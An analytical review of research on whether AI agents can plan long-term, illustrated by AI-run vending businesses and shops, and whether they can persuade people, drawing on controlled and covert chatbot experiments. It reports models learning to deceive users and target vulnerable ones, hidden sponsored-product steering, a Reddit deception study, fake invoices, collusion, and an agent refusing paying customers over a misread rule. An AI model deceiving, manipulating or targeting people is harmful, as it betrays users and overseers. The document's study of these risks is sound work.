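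The formula assumes that rewards come only at the end and that mistakes are irreversible. Many long projects give earlier signs of progress, such as weekly profits, which developers can reward. Habits that an AI learns on short tasks, such as checking its work and keeping notes, might also carry over to long ones. Human executives make ten-year plans without having practised thousands of them. The weak signal is a good reason to expect AI to improve more slowly at long-range strategy than at chess or programming, but it does not limit how good AI can become.

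Barak and Edelman also compare an AI adviser with an AI chief executive. The adviser recommends decisions for reasons that people can check, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The chief executive follows a strategy that has no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only many moves later, so the company's board has to trust it blindly. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies would work in the real world, where too many surprises would upset them. A reader of the essay objected that an AI needs only one such strategy to work. An AI that keeps correcting its plan may not need one at all, so their argument does less to rule out that kind of planning.

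### AI agents in business

Running a small business takes persistence and many decisions under uncertainty, and success can be measured by the bank balance. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an AI model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the location. Suppliers may try to cheat it or go out of business, deliveries may arrive late, and customers may demand refunds. On the September 2026 leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra came first with an average balance of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182.

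The best score has been rising by about $822 a month. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000, about four times what Astra made. At the current rate, AI would need almost five years to close the gap, though the rate may change.

An agent running a business for a year in Andon Labs' simulation never has to forecast a year ahead. It can order some stock, see what sells and adjust the next order. Andon Labs reports that the best models tend to keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and to find products at good prices. Steadiness may matter more than cleverness in this kind of task. In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), five AI agents each managed 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days, and four of the five did worse than a program that followed inventory rules.

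Many of the agents' failures come from losing track of what they have done. ZenML's *Long-Running Autonomous Agent Evaluation in Simulated and Real-World Business Environments* describes an agent that could not stop a daily rental charge, concluded it was the victim of a cybercrime and sent the FBI increasingly desperate reports. Newer models handle thousands of messages better, but their performance still declines as the messages accumulate.

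Andon Labs saw the same weakness in a real café it opened in Stockholm in April 2026, managed by Mona, an agent built on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that an Andon Labs employee suspected Mona lost all record of old orders once they fell outside its context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once. By mid-May the café had taken $5,700 in sales and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. It was still unprofitable in November. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, found that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that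 running the AI often cost at least as much as the day's takings.

Luna, the AI manager of a San Francisco shop that Andon Labs also opened in April, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna had lost track of the policy it had written and needed a reminder. An agent that loses track of its own policies cannot learn from its mistakes, however clear the feedback is.

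Better procedures can make up for some of this. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop in its San Francisco office where an agent called Claudius lost money at first. Anthropic switched to newer models, gave Claudius tools for tracking customers and stock, and made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Over the following months, loss-making weeks largely disappeared. A year after the shop opened, Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, which helped run it, told Fortune (2026) that humans probably couldn't do much better. Petersson has an obvious interest in the project, though, and an office shop has a ready supply of customers.

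A second check adds little if it tends to fail in the same cases as the first. Anthropic ran into this problem when it gave Claudius an AI boss, Seymour Cash. The boss reduced discounts by about 80 percent, but it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions at a price fixed in advance, neither agent noticed that a 1958 American law bans such deals, and a human had to tell them.

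Opponents, whether human or AI, can make a long plan harder to carry out. Anthropic also let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test Claudius, and they talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). In a version of the vending simulation where several models compete, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

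AI models have done worst at starting a business from nothing. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours none had earned anything. Qwen 3.8 had sent strangers invoices for over $12,000 of work it had not done, Grok 4.5 had spammed job seekers, and Meta's Muse had left itself idle for over 40 hours at a stretch. The spam led to public complaints and blocked email, an example of how one failed step can make the next ones harder.

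Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* tested newer models with stricter rules. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece, and all 15 lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they made 12 sales and lost $2,742 in total, not counting the cost of running the models. Fable made 11 of the sales but lost an average of $203 per business, mainly because of advertising. Astra had the smallest loss, $89 per business, because it sold nothing and spent little. It turned away paying customers because it read a rule about delivery within 24 hours too literally.

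Few human founders would make a profit in their first 77 hours either, so the losses alone are weak evidence. Fable's sales rate is stronger evidence, because it turned 1.7 percent of advertising clicks into sales, compared with about 4 percent for a typical business run by people.

The agents failed mostly because they lost track of past decisions, trusted the wrong people or misjudged simple rules. Chaos played little part. Better models and memory systems could probably fix much of this, so the failures are weak evidence of how well a more capable AI could plan over months or years. Given these failures, though, today's agents are unlikely to be able to carry out such a plan without human help.

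Success in these tests would not prove that an agent could carry out a long plan to gain power, because running a shop is unusually forgiving. Mona could order too many gloves and still open the café the next morning, and the sales figures arrived every evening. An agent trying to gain political power over several years would get less frequent and more ambiguous feedback, and some of its mistakes would alert people able to stop it.

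## How persuasive are AI systems in conversation, and does prediction explain it?

A persuader in conversation gets feedback much faster than a political schemer, because the listener answers within seconds. The persuader also doesn't have to predict far ahead, and mostly needs to know how the listener will respond to the next message. If better prediction gives AI systems influence over people, the effect should be easiest to find in conversation.

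In most experiments, people rate how far they agree with a statement, from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation. The persuasive effect is the average shift compared with a control group, in percentage points.

### How prediction could help

Suppose an AI system drafts several messages, predicts how much each would move a particular listener, and sends the one with the highest prediction. Let σ be the standard deviation of the drafts' true effects on that listener, and r the correlation between the predicted and true effects. If both follow a bell curve, a draft whose prediction is one standard deviation above average has a true effect that is r × σ above average, on average. The highest of n predictions will be about E(n) standard deviations above average, where E(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. The expected gain over sending a random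 draft is therefore

r × σ × E(n)

E(n) is about 1.5 for 10 drafts, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. With 100 drafts and a σ of 2 points, for example, a weak predictor with an r of 0.3 would add 1.5 points, and a perfect one would add 5. Writing 1,000 drafts instead of 100 would increase these gains by only about 30 percent, while doubling r would double them.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tried a version of this procedure. They trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At every turn, another model wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Choosing replies this way added 2.32 points to the effect of two open-weight Llama models, and made the smaller one at least as persuasive as a standard version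 of the much larger GPT-4o. Conversations averaged seven turns, so if every turn contributed equally, each choice added about a third of a point. By the formula, that makes r × σ only about 0.2 points per reply.

For commercial models such as GPT-4.5, the gain was just 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies may be too similar (a small σ in the formula) for the choice to matter much. They expect choosing among replies written with different strategies to work better.

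Other evidence suggests that competent messages differ by less than the 2 points in the illustration. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 language models write 720 political messages and found that the largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. A 2026 study of human persuaders by Hackenburg and colleagues found a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points between individuals in the same group. If messages varied that little, even using perfect prediction to pick the best of 100 drafts would gain less than 2 points.

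However, these are differences between averages over many listeners, so a message that is no better than others on average may still be much better for one person. Nobody can measure this directly, because the same person can't hear two different opening messages for the first time.

An AI system can also use prediction to persuade someone it knows nothing about, by choosing messages that work on most people. Language models are already fairly good at this, as their forecasts of survey experiments showed. Choosing the best message for a particular person requires predicting how that person differs from the average, which has proved much harder.

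### AI against skilled humans

Many earlier studies compared AI with ordinary people who had little reason to try hard. Hackenburg and colleagues compared it with much stronger persuaders in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three experiments, each conversation was about one of ten British policy positions and typically lasted six exchanges and 14 minutes. The researchers told six AI models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to persuade by providing information. They did not tell the people being persuaded whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

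| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The tournament had 1,154 entrants, and roughly the top tenth advanced to face the AI. The canvassers had each held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the ten policy positions themselves and were paid to research them for about eight hours. The best human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000.

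For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI. It also showed them how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the listener, and what the AI would have said at any point. They then made 54 percent more factual claims per conversation, but their effect on listeners rose by only about 1 point, which could easily be chance. They were 6.0 points behind the AI in the same experiment before the coaching and 4.1 points behind after it.

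AI was more persuasive than humans on all ten policy positions. The highest estimate for any individual human was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI average, so the lead did not come from a few weak human persuaders. Among listeners who at first opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on which group the human came from.

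The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised over £800,000. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Linch thinks Hackenburg and colleagues overstate this result, because people may decide differently about larger sums. The experiment does show that AI's advantage extends from stated beliefs to behaviour, at least when acting costs very little.

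Most of the change in opinion did not last. In September 2026, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same policies again, a median of ten months after their conversations. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The fading seems to be gradual, since 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

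### AI's lead vanished at human speed

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words. The AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. To find out how much length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI systems write replies of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending them. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

The slower AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted AI. Listeners' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, almost twice the fall in their ratings of how well it understood them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers accounted for the number of claims in each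 conversation, they could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

Shorter messages removed the AI's lead, which suggests that the lead did not come from finding the right words for each listener. Word choice should matter as much in a short message, and might matter more. The slower AI still matched expert humans, so it may have been adapting to its listeners about as well as they were. But any advantage it had over the coached debaters was probably no more than 1.6 points, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval.

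The number of claims may not be the whole explanation. The restriction changed the length, speed and content of the messages together, so the experiment cannot fully separate their effects. The reported increase of 1.6 claims, or 54 percent, implies that the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation. They still tied with an AI that made 12, so each of their claims was apparently more persuasive on average. Perhaps they chose claims that suited the listener better, or perhaps each additional claim adds less.

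Hackenburg and colleagues offer several possible reasons why messages with more claims are more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or listeners may treat a long list as a sign of a strong case. A third possibility is that more claims make the listener more likely to hear the one they find most convincing. If so, an AI that can send 37 claims does not need to predict which one will work, and better prediction would be most valuable when messages must be short, as in a text message or a remark in a meeting.

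Hackenburg and colleagues found similar results in their 2025 experiments, in which 76,977 British adults talked to 19 language models about 707 political issues. They randomly assigned the model one of eight instructions for each conversation. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence made it 2.29 points more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two methods that depend more on understanding the listener did worse than that basic instruction to be persuasive: moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's views. Simon describes a separate study of elections in the United States, Canada and Poland in which relevant facts and evidence also seemed to be what persuaded voters.

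### How much does knowing the listener add?

Fears about personalised political messages go back at least to Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used Facebook data to target voters. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of personalising AI persuasion. They gave models the listener's initial opinion and written reasons for it, trained models on conversations that included personal details such as age, education and party, and used such details to help predict which reply would work best. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, about 5 percent of the average persuasive effect of 9.4 points, and none of the methods added more than 1 point.

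Other studies have found larger benefits. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 received demographic facts about its human opponents and out-persuaded a human in about two thirds of trials. That figure compares a personalised AI with a human, so it combines the benefit of the personal facts with GPT-4's other advantages. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites research in which messages tailored to people's personalities or values beat generic ones. But *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which GPT-4's messages, tailored using up to nine personal attributes, did no better on average than a well-written generic message.

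Guessing wrong about the listener can make a message less effective. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of charity appeals. Appeals tailored to the right kind of person raised more than generic ones in only one of the studies, while appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently raised less. The evidence is still thin. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly used personalisation. Akbulut and colleagues think some of the disagreement between studies arises because researchers personalise messages in different ways.

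A model given no information about the listener can still learn from what the listener writes, so the 0.43 points may understate how much adapting to the individual matters. A comparison with fixed messages gives a rough upper limit on that effect. In the 2025 experiments, talking to GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written in advance, and the difference was 52 percent for GPT-4.5. A message written without any knowledge of the reader therefore had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation. Conversations also take longer and contain more facts, so adapting to the individual probably accounts for much less than a third of AI's persuasive power today.

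*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly with a game. A persuader tries to get a listener to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows everything about the proposals, but the listener lacks some of the facts. Revealing two particular facts would win the listener over, but revealing everything would lead a rational listener to choose a different proposal. In half the conditions the persuader can see what the listener knows and wants, and in the other half the persuader has to ask. The table shows how often humans and OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, succeeded as persuaders.

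| Listener | o3, views hidden | o3, views shown | Humans, views hidden | Humans, views shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program that reasons strictly from the facts | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| People playing an assigned role | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own views | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

When the listener was a program, o3 had to understand it to persuade it, and failed when it had to gather the information itself. It revealed more facts than the humans did and asked fewer questions about what the listener knew or wanted. The same approach worked at least as well as the humans' when the listeners were real people. Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade people without planning around their beliefs and wishes.

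The 94 percent figure suggests that o3 could use knowledge about a listener well when it was given that knowledge. But the figure comes from only 18 games, and the gain from seeing people's views was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded fewer games from the analysis. Such knowledge is also unusually useful in this game because the wrong fact can lose the game, whereas the same facts may work on most people in an argument about tax policy. A chatbot that remembered months of conversations would already have much of the information that o3 failed to ask for, so personalisation could become more valuable than it was in these experiments.

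### Lies and false identities

Persuading people with many true and relevant facts is fair, but AI systems' claims are not always true. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. Lying did not explain the models' persuasiveness, since another model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one told to use facts. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether listeners thought it had lied. A dishonest persuader can therefore use more claims than an honest one, with little risk of being caught, at least in a single conversation.

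The best-known test of AI manipulation outside a laboratory took place in 2025 on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds. Researchers from Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to argue there through several anonymous accounts, and dropped the study after a public backlash. Linch reports that the accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of real users at changing minds. One account posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

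In an OpenAI test based on the same forum, contractors rated GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile. The freedom to lie in the secret experiment may explain some of the difference, but so may the measures used, since that experiment counted changed minds and OpenAI collected ratings. Linch considers the secret experiment more realistic because people who misuse AI will also break rules. However, its targets were unusually receptive because they had asked for counterarguments. A persuader also needs little insight into the individual reader to choose a false identity, since the topic of the post is enough to go on.

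Google DeepMind's experiments suggest that the usual manipulative tactics may not make a model much more persuasive, and that how often a model uses them is a poor guide to how often they work. Akbulut and colleagues gave a Gemini model a hidden goal and, with some participants, also told it to use tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt. In conversations about public policy, the model used at least one such tactic in 30.3 percent of its replies when told to and in 8.8 percent otherwise, yet it changed opinions about equally often with or without the instruction. But in the health experiment, where people chose between two invented supplements, the model reversed more people's preferences when told to manipulate.

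### Learning whom to manipulate

AI systems can also learn to manipulate people without being told to, if manipulation earns them better ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models to get a thumbs-up from users simulated by another language model. In one scenario, when a booking tool failed and the user could not see the error, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users asked a therapy chatbot about urges such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage those urges because those users rewarded encouragement.

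The therapy experiment is the clearest case in which prediction makes manipulation more effective. When only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions, and it gave them that encouragement while giving everyone else sensible advice. It did this even when the descriptions did not explicitly say that the users were gullible.

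Predicting whom to approach may help a manipulator more than predicting which words to use. Suppose that 2 percent of a million users are susceptible, and that a system correctly identifies 90 percent of them but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other users. It would flag 27,800 people, of whom 18,000, or 65 percent, would be susceptible. If the manipulator messaged everyone instead, only 2 percent of the recipients would be susceptible, however persuasive the message. An experiment that reports only the average effect on a random sample would hardly measure the advantage of such targeting.

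Safety measures were not very effective. Adding ordinary safety examples hardly reduced the harmful encouragement, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. When another model removed the worst conversations from the training data, the booking model stopped lying but learned to steer users away from booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change, even when every simulated user had rewarded bad behaviour during training. They showed no change when only 2 percent of the therapy chatbot's users had rewarded it.

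Williams and colleagues tested their models on simulated users, partly because testing on real people could have been unethical. Simulated users may be easier to fool or to tell apart than real people. The paper cites a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings taught models to mislead real evaluators about whether the models' answers were correct. This supports the basic mechanism in a less dangerous setting, but the study did not involve looking for especially vulnerable people.

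### Can AI persuade people against their own interests?

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Getting people to agree with a policy or give pennies to charity hardly tests this, because neither does people much harm. In a better test, the persuader would try to get people to make a choice that leaves them worse off.

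*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When people used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent chose one. When a chatbot tried to sell them the sponsored books, 61.2 percent did. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered this to 55.5 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide what it was doing, 40.7 percent still chose a sponsored book, and fewer than one person in six noticed any bias.

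The chatbot served a seller's interest, but the customers may have lost very little, because the sponsored books were chosen at random from the same catalogue. These customers were about as likely as others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. After Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points. The experiment shows that AI can steer people who don't much mind which option they get. That could matter to someone seeking power, since many officials and managers make decisions they have no strong feelings about.

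*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) describes a trial in which 233 people discussed financial and emotional decisions with AI agents. Those whose agent had a hidden incentive became more likely to favour harmful options over the best ones. Akbulut and colleagues had participants risk real bonus money, but no more than a few dollars, and the investment funds and supplements were fictitious. They explain that causing real harm in an experiment would be unethical, so researchers can't fully test the most worrying kind of persuasion.

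In the closest test so far, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*) paid people for correct quiz answers while a persuader, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for one of two options. The human persuaders earned money for succeeding. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 45.7 percent of the time with Claude and 35.4 percent with a human. Some would have chosen it anyway, but Claude's misleading advice lowered quiz takers' accuracy, and so their earnings, compared with people who took the quiz alone.

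In a narrow sense, Claude therefore outperformed humans at getting people to act against their own interests. This does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because the human persuaders were online workers with no special training. The quiz takers also believed they were choosing the right answer, so they never knowingly gave anything up. Persuading someone to hand over their savings or break the law is a different task, unless the persuader can first convince them that it is safe or justified.

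Claude's influence also weakened over the ten questions, while the human persuaders' did not. Liu and colleagues attribute this to quiz takers discovering that Claude's advice was unreliable. An AI that misled the same people repeatedly would have to stick to claims they could not check, or persuade them to do something irreversible before they realized they were being misled.

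## How much of that persuasion survives in ordinary life?

The people in most of these experiments had agreed to talk to a persuader, usually for pay, about a topic that researchers had chosen. In ordinary life, an AI system first has to get someone to listen. To test how much difference this makes, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave thousands of people a chatbot to use for their own purposes and secretly told it to try to change some users' minds (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026).

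### A chatbot with a hidden instruction

Velez and colleagues built a chatbot much like ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. For the first four weeks, they paid participants to do tasks with it, such as planning trips, so that people would get used to it and trust it. In August 2026 they randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups.

For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version of the chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. It could raise UBI only when a conversation already touched on a related subject, such as jobs or taxes, and could add only a sentence or two of argument, at most once per conversation. Another 1,106 people used the chatbot without this instruction. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot,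 but at the end they had one conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view. Everyone could talk about whatever they liked, and earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

The researchers picked UBI to give the chatbot a good chance of persuading people. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it is relevant to many everyday conversations about work and money.

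| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes to UBI (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

On a five-point scale, the covert chatbot moved opinions by 0.05 points and the open conversation by 0.49. The covert effect was barely statistically significant across all three questions together, and not significant on the question about $1,500 a month. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect built up over time.

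### Rare openings and weak messages

The figure of 0.034 is an intention-to-treat effect. It compares everyone who had the persuasive chatbot with everyone who did not, whether or not the chatbot ever raised UBI with them. If the chatbot changes only the minds of people it reaches, then

intention-to-treat effect = share of people reached × average effect on those reached

A powerful message can therefore look weak if few people see it. If covert argument had been as effective as the open conversation but had reached only one person in ten, the average effect would have been 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036, almost exactly what Velez and colleagues found.

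In fact it reached more people than that. Sixty percent had at least one conversation in which the chatbot mentioned UBI, though they had few such conversations, averaging 3.0 when it was arguing for UBI and 1.8 when it was arguing against. Some of these mentions did not argue the intended side. If we count only those that did, the hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard at least one by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people reached, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. So limited exposure roughly halved the effect, and the weakness of the messages reduced it by another factor of five.

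After five weeks, the chatbot had raised UBI with only a third of the group. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggestions for economic topics to every participant's home page. They estimate that reaching 60 percent without these changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

The messages were probably weak because they were short. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named UBI totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in a typical open one. Hackenburg and colleagues had found that AI loses its lead over expert humans when it has to write briefly and slowly, and a passing remark leaves room for even less argument.

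Timing also favoured the open conversation, because participants gave their opinions immediately after it, whereas the covert remarks might have come weeks before the survey. About a quarter of the participants had a conversation suited to raising UBI within 24 hours of the final survey. Among them, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 standard deviations, twice the overall figure. These people may have differed from the rest in other ways, but the result suggests that some of the gap between the two methods comes from persuasion fading over time. Velez and colleagues cancelled a follow-up survey because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 effect would have lasted.

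Repeated attempts did not seem to make the chatbot more persuasive. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings for persuasion the chatbot would find. The third of participants with the most predicted openings went on to have 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions changed no more. However, even the top third averaged fewer than two such conversations, so this is little evidence of what dozens might do.

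A hidden instruction can work better when people are sure to discuss the topic. In a side test before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media. Without telling them, the researchers had instructed it to argue to some people that social media is good for mental health and to give others a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect was still 0.10 three weeks later, and after about nine weeks it was 0.03, which could be chance. So secrecy did not prevent persuasion, at least while people were paid to keep to the subject.

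A company could make its chatbot raise political topics more often, but users might object. Even the restrained version made people slightly more likely to say the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them (by 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they used it about as much as other participants did during the experiment. The open persuader was far more obvious, raising people's ratings of how hard it was trying to persuade them by 1.55 standard deviations.

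### Getting people to listen

Simon argues that getting someone's attention is much harder than being persuasive. Tadepalli similarly contrasts experiments with canvassing, where the canvasser has to start talking before the resident shuts the door. People in an experiment have already volunteered to read long, detailed messages. They also tend to treat the AI as a trustworthy source, and their willingness to take part suggests they don't hold their views very strongly.

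Campaign costs support this argument. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen, Kalla and others that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is only about a quarter to a half because the estimate includes the cost of reaching people. AI does much less to reduce that cost, although it can write a conversation for almost nothing.

People also rarely bring up politics with chatbots on their own. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, about five weeks before the midterm elections. Only 0.51 percent were about elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked for a recommendation on how to vote. Politics, public policy and social issues of any kind came up in 5.75 percent. On the researchers' own platform, 0.3 percent of conversations were about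 immigration and 0.04 percent were about abortion.

Many people are also reluctant to talk politics with an AI that approaches them. Tadepalli reports that when one campaign in the 2026 midterms used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7 percent replied. Of those, 10 to 20 percent kept talking for an hour or more. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in the journal *Science*, reports that 73 of 8,000 people, about 0.9 percent, were willing to discuss politics with an AI.

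With a reply rate of 1.7 percent, a campaign that texts 100,000 voters gets 1,700 conversations. If each were as persuasive as the open conversation about UBI, which moved support by 21 percentage points, the campaign would gain about 360 supporters, or 0.36 percent of the people it texted. If only the 170 to 340 people who kept talking for an hour were persuaded at that rate, it would gain between 36 and 71. Many of these new supporters would probably return to their earlier views before election day.

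### Elections and influence operations

Election campaigns would have strong reasons to use AI persuasion if it were already powerful outside experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes a growing number of American campaigns trying AI text conversations in 2026. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, tried them despite being "personally pretty against AI". The systems can hold thousands of conversations a day and record what voters care about, and some also try to change voters' minds.

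Campaigns' spending on AI-generated ads was much more visible. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that they spent over 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 election cycle, and that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 percent of the ads. The Republicans then lost heavily. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026), Republican strategists said that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

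Tadepalli adds that effective AI messaging should have produced a late swing to the Republicans that polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

This is weak evidence about what AI can do. The Republicans might have lost by more without the ads, and any voters the ads won over early would already have shown up in the polls. Political ads usually have small effects, which a four-point polling error could easily hide. More importantly, an AI-generated video has none of the advantages that AI has in conversation, such as answering objections with a stream of facts. The election does show that having far more AI-generated ads than the other side does not guarantee a win. The low reply rate to AI texts is more relevant, though it comes from a single campaign.

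Javaid (2026) reports in *Postmortem of AI ads* that data gathered during this election will help AI companies aim future ads at very specific audiences. Better data may not make the ads much more convincing, since personalisation added little in most persuasion experiments. It could still help campaigns avoid wasting money on people who would ignore the ads.

Foreign propagandists have fewer scruples than campaigns, but their early results were no better. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on covert operations that used ChatGPT, including some from Russia, China and Iran. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such efforts spread. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else did. But that report is more than two years old, and the operations used much weaker models than today's. It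 also covers only operations that OpenAI caught, and the most skilful ones may be the hardest to catch.

Linch puts more weight on this lack of visible effects than on the experimental results, and his or her best guess is that current AI is somewhere between the median human and the median professional at persuasion in the broad sense. The experiments alone would suggest a higher rating, but they test narrow tasks in contrived settings, and AI persuasion seems to have had much less effect on the world than one would expect from professional-level skill.

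Linch also gives a reason to rate AI higher. Practical and ethical limits keep researchers from showing everything a model can do. The secret Reddit experiment suggested this when it got better results than OpenAI's test of the same model. AI's reach may also be low partly because few people have tried to use it this way so far. If campaigns only began to use AI for conversations with voters in 2026, their results mostly reflect inexperience with a new tool and are weaker evidence of what it could eventually do.

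### What the field experiment leaves open

Velez and colleagues tested one topic, and they expect smaller effects in prominent elections and on issues where people have already taken sides. A company could instead push its users to the left or right in general, rather than on a single issue, which would give its chatbot many more opportunities to persuade them. But this would change the chatbot's answers on many subjects, so outsiders who regularly asked it the same questions would have more chances to notice.

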